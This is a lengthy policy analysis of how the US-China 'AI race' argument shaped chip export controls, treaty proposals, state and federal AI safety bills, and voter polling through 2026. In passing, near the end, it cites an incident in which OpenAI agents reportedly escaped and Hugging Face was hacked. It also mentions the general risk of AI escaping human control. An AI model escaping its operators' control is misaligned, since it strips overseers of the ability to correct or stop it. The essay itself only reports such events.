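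American policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either. A government that believed its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips. Yet the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it also began reviewing advanced chip exports case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*.

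Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that talk of a race will create one. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that the United States means to get superintelligence first and keep the advantage, they may decide they have to compete.

### How chip controls look from Beijing

International relations scholars call this problem a security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, another sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Amodei wants chip controls to stop China from gaining military dominance, but he also writes that he wants democracies to have that dominance. A Chinese official who reads his essays has no way to check that democracies would use it only for defense. Outsiders can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side is likely to assume the worst.

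In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traced such a spiral in 2025. By May of that year China had retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and he expected the ban to stop production at some Western electric carmakers. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs at the time, so chips may not have been the only reason. Triolo also feared that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* similarly forecasts a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

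China has been suspicious of American chips even when the United States relaxed the controls. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would be allowed to sell the H20 to China again, the Chinese government summoned the company to explain an alleged hidden capability in its chips. Nvidia denied that they had one. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) expected China to respond by keeping such chips out of government and defense purchases and pushing harder for self-sufficiency. The 2026 plan to use mostly Chinese chips in new data centers fits that forecast, though China had wanted its own chips long before the controls.

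Race talk also causes trouble for people in China who worry about AI safety. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that at a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant brought up the new American AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, said the race frame "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". These are only two accounts, but they describe a problem similar to the one in Washington, where opponents of AI rules point to China.

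The United States and its partners have also made contact harder. They left Chinese institutions out of the international network of government AI safety institutes, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its list of restricted buyers. In February 2025, Chinese researchers launched a government-supported counterpart to the institutes and proposed working with other countries to prevent serious AI risks.

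President Xi sounded equally cooperative in July 2026, when he said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization might help with safety, but it is also a good way to win customers for Chinese AI.

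### The case for controls and a lead

Supporters of chip controls can answer much of this by pointing out that taking chips away from a Chinese company doesn't force an American one to hurry. It may even relieve some of the pressure. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, so a wider gap could make a race less likely. China's reaction is a drawback, but so far it has not canceled the benefit of the controls, since Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

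Supporters can also argue that an agreement to hold back would be very hard to check. Katzke and Futerman discuss the best-known explanation for why arms control is rare, from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but if they see too much, they learn secrets that make the country easier to attack. Agreements therefore work best for weapons that look different from civilian goods and are separate from the rest of the economy.

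Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails this test but think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need enormous data centers and no business would depend on it yet. The second reason has weakened because AI companies now sell their best models to the public and use the same models to help build the next ones, so an inspector could not easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business. Enormous data centers are easier to find, but a government could hide one inside a steelworks that already draws a lot of power. Even for Huawei's data center at Horinger, which is publicly known, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate was about four times the low end.

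Verification could also fail when countries need it most. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but makes its final stage unstable. A country that believes it is weeks from superintelligence has the most to gain from breaking the agreement, and its rivals have the least time to respond. Katzke and Futerman reply that two states that greatly fear a race need only moderate confidence in each other. By the formula above, they are right if winning alone is worth little, but wrong if it is worth almost as much as peace.

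A third defense of the lead is that China will negotiate seriously only when it is losing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's version, in which the United States offers a deal once it is clearly going to win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the benefits, and would accept limits on superintelligence because it had no better choice. This makes some sense, because a country that expects to win or draw level gives up more by accepting limits than one that expects to lose.

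But a country that is behind may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports this effect as its main finding. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and wanted to offer the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project. His plan works only if China is sure it has lost but is not yet desperate enough to attack. Nobody knows how long that period would last or whether either side would recognize it.

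Both camps would pressure China to negotiate. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, proposes that President Trump first "force China to the negotiating table" by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence, "at home and abroad". Amodei would also use American strength to get China to talk, but he would keep American projects going in the meantime.

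### What opponents of racing want instead

The campaign group PauseAI wants governments to agree on a treaty that stops companies from training more powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to make them safe. Researchers at MIRI have drafted such an agreement. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, forbid research aimed at superintelligence and track chips to make sure members comply. The researchers admit the political will for it does not yet exist.

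The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Voters who favor waiting might change their minds if they thought China would not wait.

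Katzke and Futerman would limit only projects working on the most capable general systems and leave other military AI, such as autonomous drones, to separate agreements. They suggest starting with talks between American and Chinese officials and technical experts. The two governments could then combine satellite monitoring, outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips, and eventually set up an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

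Supporters of a treaty disagree about how to enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike, even at the risk of a wider war. Katzke and Futerman hope that once leaders understand the danger, fear of such a war will be enough to make countries comply.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last once better algorithms let people build it on widely available hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research, which a country can do without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. An American company that learned how to control a very capable system would have the same reason to tell its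 Chinese competitors, though it would first have to be sure the method did not also make their models more powerful.

Export controls could also both help and hinder a treaty that relies on tracking chips. Tracking is easiest while a few companies outside China make nearly all the advanced chips, and the controls already require governments to find out where those chips go. But the controls encourage China to make its own chips, and inspectors could count those only with China's help.

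## What the China argument won and lost in Washington

Safety advocates who used the China argument hoped to change policy, so one test of the argument is what governments did next. The advocates asked for some measures that would hold China back, such as chip controls and action against smuggling and distillation. They also asked for measures that would make a catastrophe less likely even if the dangerous model were American, such as mandatory tests, published safety plans and a government power to block a release. Between January 2025 and December 2026, Washington fought over the chip measures constantly and reversed itself on several, but Congress passed no law to prevent a catastrophe caused by an American company's model.

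### Two years of decisions on chips

In January 2025 Amodei wanted the government to ban sales of the H20 to China. In April it came close by requiring Nvidia to get a license for those sales. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In May the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had wanted to tighten, and in July the administration decided to allow H20 sales to China after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

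Supporters of the controls had an especially bad week in December 2025. On December 2, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, which was also the title of his statement (Chhabra, 2025). According to Transformer, he had been among the officials behind the 2022 controls. Within days, congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act, which the Senate had already passed as part of its version of the bill, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

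The H20 scores about 2,400 on the government's measure of total chip performance, half the level that required a full license under the October 2023 rules. The H200 scores about 15,800. Less than a year after Amodei asked for a ban on the H20, Trump was letting Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful by that measure.

Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the act, later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

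Banks tried again in 2026. By mid-July he had put a new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's next defense bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The defense bill is a good place for a disputed measure, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that lawmakers were moving to include three export-control measures in all. Faisal describes what each of them would do:

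- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would also deal with Chinese companies renting such chips abroad. Congress would have 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
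- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, after giving those countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

In November a scandal gave the bills new momentum. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies this. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports, Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

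Huang was back in his job before the end of the month. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed from a lawmaker to go into the final defense package, which Congress had not yet passed.

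Even if all three bills become law, they will not restore the sales limits in force when DeepSeek released R1. Officials could still license the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell chips, case by case. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, but a later administration or a change in Chinese demand could revive the trade. None of the bills deals with distillation.

The administration has a mixed record on enforcement too. It prosecuted smugglers and issued the November rule on renting chips, and the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies. But *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) also reported on documents showing that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Reuters found that lawmakers were angry at the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese firms to a trade blacklist.

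### What happened to the safety measures

The United States and Britain kept their government testing institutes but took "safety" out of the names. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The British government said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The American center still tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses foreign models, and Anthropic later cited its finding about DeepSeek and malicious requests.

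Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that this center work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, for screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for ways to verify where chips are. Anthropic had asked for several of these in March, but the White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic's were decisive. The plan did not require developers to submit to tests, and it told federal agencies to consider whether a state had burdensome AI rules before giving that state money for AI.

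Safety advocates' clearest victory in Congress that year was the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House passed the ban in May as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, as Abiri recounts in a law review article. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed the ban in the Senate, but on July 1 he joined the 99–1 vote to remove it from the bill.

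This was the worst defeat of the period for the China argument, which opponents of regulation were using. The coalition that beat them included Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's groups. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. Amodei had opposed the ban as too blunt, but catastrophic risk was a small part of the debate.

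California and New York enacted the first binding American laws on catastrophic risk from the largest models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. Supporters of the two laws mostly cited transparency and public safety.

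Trump responded to such laws in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules in court. One reason given in the executive order's opening section was that the United States was in a race with its adversaries.

By 2026 the administration was less sure of its position. A White House economic adviser said on Fox Business that officials were considering safety tests for AI models before release, similar to the approval process for drugs. About a month later, David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, told the same network that the country could lose the race to China if it had an "FDA for AI" (*People around the world see a winner on AI*). On June 2 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Senator Elizabeth Warren cites in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Chairman Tim Scott re AI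 hearing*. The order did not end the argument about whether companies should be required or only invited to submit their models for review.

Congress took up the question in several bills. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind but frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) wrote that it could become the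 first comprehensive federal framework for the most capable models.

The strongest proposal came from a bipartisan group of senators in September. Their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On September 10, Gold (2026) expected the senators to introduce it as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, Gold (2026) wrote that they disagreed about how far to go, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Both reports came out before Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", so his essay did not start the talks. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional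 leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Warren was already talking about fighting for AI regulation "in the coming Congress".

In return for safety rules, supporters of regulation had to offer companies some version of what they had wanted since before DeepSeek, which was one national rule instead of many state ones. Both the Obernolte draft and the Senate draft did this. For safety advocates, the trade makes sense only if the federal rules are stronger than the state laws they replace. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 and RAISE could leave companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

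### The race argument against regulation

American technology companies were using China to argue against regulation long before DeepSeek. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. Transformer describes both episodes.

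The argument was also prominent in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the China argument may have had little to do with his decision. In his veto message, he objected instead that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

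On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it, so R1 can't have been the reason. But Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei used R1 to argue for chip controls.

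People who wanted to sell chips to China also talked about winning. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks agreed, because he thought victory meant that the world ran on American technology. On this view, if Chinese developers use American chips, American companies earn the money and set the standards. Amodei and Sacks both wanted the United States to win, but they disagreed about whether selling Nvidia chips to China helped or hurt. The answer depended on whether one expected AGI to arrive soon and be decisive, and several Trump administration officials did not.

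The industry put a lot of money behind its version of the China argument. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two political funds and financed the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

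Some people used the same language to oppose talking to China at all. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Even so, Bessent was soon preparing to lead the American side in the administration's own talks with China.

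The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the general pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice". By this he means the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than anything oversight could prevent. If every country reasons this way, all of them drop their safeguards and all of them become less secure. Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, does not dispute that AI raises real security problems. He argues that dropping the rules makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

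- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down a great deal.
- Racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

He rejects all three assumptions. He disputes that a lead would last by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The American lead has stayed short, but this objection also counts against safety advocates who hope to build a long one. His argument about the cost of rules relies partly on research about environmental regulation, which is a loose comparison. Scott Alexander's low estimate of what testing and disclosure would cost supports him more directly. The third assumption is false if an American company is likely to lose control of its own system, but someone who thinks that unlikely will not be persuaded by the rest of his argument.

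Abiri's pattern fits the ten-year ban, the December 2025 order and much of the industry's lobbying. But it also implies a steady loss of rules, which has not happened. The Senate rejected the ban, two states passed safety laws, and by 2026 members of both parties were drafting federal bills. American politicians often talked as if they had to choose between rules and beating China, but many of them still voted for rules.

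### Whether the China argument changed lawmakers' minds

There is very little direct evidence that safety advocates persuaded lawmakers by talking about China. Hearing records show that lawmakers use this language, but not where they got it or whether it changed a vote. Scott opened the December hearing by declaring that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His reasons were sovereignty, dominance and opportunity for Americans. He did not rely on Anthropic for the view that China was a rival, and he did not mention AI escaping human control.

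At the same hearing, Warren said that Congress needed to rein in the unlimited development of AI. She then told her colleagues that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", nobody wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Chip controls can unite Scott and Warren because a senator can vote for them without agreeing to regulate anyone in America. That makes them easier to pass, but a vote for them doesn't indicate how a senator will vote on a safety bill.

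Some lawmakers did link AI safety to competition with China. In a June 2026 statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren warned in a single sentence about the risks of AI growing nearer and millions more American chips going to China. At that month's hearing, members of both parties said that the United States could lose its technological edge unless it strengthened safeguards around AI (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026). Anthropic had been trying to make this link since its advice to the White House. The lawmakers' statements are evidence that the argument was circulating, but so far no safety law has come out of it.

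The best experiment on lawmakers is older and concerns a different kind of risk. For *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 state legislators in late 2021 to invite them to a webinar on AI. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the organization behind the webinar. Some were about economic and geopolitical competition, and others were about social and ethical problems. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

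The researchers counted who clicked on the material or signed up for the webinar. A story raised engagement by 30% compared with the plain description, and expert information did about as well. Material about competition drew no more engagement than material about ethics in either party. In 2021, then, advocates did not need to talk about China to get politicians' attention, at least in the state capitols.

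The study is limited evidence on this question because it measured clicks, not votes, and tested state legislators, who do not run foreign policy. Its ethical stories were about harms that had already happened to someone, whereas catastrophic risk is mostly about the future. It was also done before ChatGPT and R1 existed. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on members of Congress that compares a message about China with one about losing control of AI.

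*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an earlier survey experiment in which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tested messages about a US-China arms race on the general public. Most of the messages did little to change people's preferences, but one about the risks of an arms race lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The survey predates events that might have changed people's minds.

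In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on small groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's escaped agents and the hack of Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

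Focus groups can't show how large the effect would be among voters, and the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, a plain account of an American accident seems to have persuaded conservatives to take catastrophic risk seriously. That is awkward for advocates who thought conservatives would do so only if the risk was presented as a contest with China. But the accident had not yet happened in January 2025, when advocates had to choose their arguments.

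### What voters wanted

Polls also suggest that safety was an easier argument to make than many advocates assumed. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. The table gives some of the results by party, from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Measure | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 72% | 61% |
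| Government testing for national security risks | 65% | 56% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 71% | 65% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Government-led safety standards | 61% | 67% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 83% | 84% |

Republicans supported the security measures more than Democrats did, but more Republicans supported mandatory safety tests than national security tests. On these numbers, describing tests as a matter of national security did not make them more popular with the people it was meant to win over. The seven-point gap between the two kinds of tests is not conclusive, because the questions also differed in other wording and the sample included only about 340 Republicans. The last row comes from a question that asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to produce high agreement.

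In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them (Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The firm's March 2025 survey, two months after R1, had a similar result, though a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. TIME had reported comparable doubts about racing in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, described another poll with a similar result, but the artists' coalition that paid for it had its own reasons for wanting limits on AI.

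Other surveys are more favorable to the race argument. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a survey of 2,000 people, who were not asked to give anything up for that leadership. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the AI leader, which suggests that the country was close to evenly split. In the Reagan National Defense Survey of December 2026, 57% wanted strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% did not (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

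Chip controls and safety rules both have public support, and the rules have had it since early 2025, so public opinion can't explain why Congress came closer to passing the chip bills. It may help explain why blocking state AI regulation was so hard, because only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

### What might have happened without the China argument

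Nobody can know how 2025 would have gone if safety advocates had refused to talk about beating China. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Banks's two attempts to restrict chip sales. Both times he argued that America should not help its main adversary and got a measure into the Senate's defense bill, and Nvidia had a great deal of money at stake. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final bill in December 2025, but they kept the AI Overwatch Act a year later.

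The China argument was the same in both years, so it can't account for the difference. The scandal at Nvidia is a better explanation. It turned a technical dispute about licenses into a story about spying, and it weakened the company that had done most to defeat the earlier bill. Banks said at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support it. Kimi K3 and the growing evidence of smuggling probably helped too. The China argument may still have been necessary, since lawmakers who didn't see China as a rival would have had little reason to care where the chips went. But other people would have made it anyway. The Biden administration had justified the 2022 controls by pointing to the Chinese military, and Johnson, Scott and Banks gave much the same reason in 2026.

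Anthropic's support still helped somewhat, because most of the technology industry opposed stricter controls, including a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. As a leading AI company, Anthropic could tell senators that the controls would not ruin American AI. Nvidia would have found it easier to speak for the industry if Anthropic had stayed out of the argument. Anthropic's support might have mattered in a close vote, but it was not enough in December 2025.

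Incidents seem to have helped safety bills more than any argument about China did. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos Preview showed that a company could build a model too dangerous to release widely, and OpenAI's disclosures began in July. The Senate draft, which included a power to block unsafe models, followed in September. This timing is at best weak evidence that the incidents drove the bills, because the Obernolte draft came out before OpenAI's agents escaped, and lawmakers in both parties had other complaints about AI, including lost jobs, harm to children and the cost of data centers.

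The China argument may also have helped advocates gain access to lawmakers. A Senate subcommittee invited Anthropic to testify at a hearing about China, and it is hard to imagine the same subcommittee inviting PauseAI. But that access did not stop the Pentagon from labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months later, despite what Amodei had written about defeating autocratic adversaries. Advocates who did not use the argument could still influence policy. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became state law without it, despite opposition from its loudest users.

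The industry had been using the China argument since 2017 and could have kept using it without safety advocates, but it might have lost useful support if they had refused to make the argument. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei conceded that China would jump ahead if Americans slowed down, which was the main claim of people trying to stop safety bills. An advocate who refused to frame AI as a race could have disputed that claim, as Alexander did.

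Such an advocate would still have needed an answer for people who were sincerely worried about China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results on a larger scale. In December 2025, people in seven countries, including the United States and China, were shown hypothetical AI rules with different aims and different bodies in charge. They generally preferred safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones.
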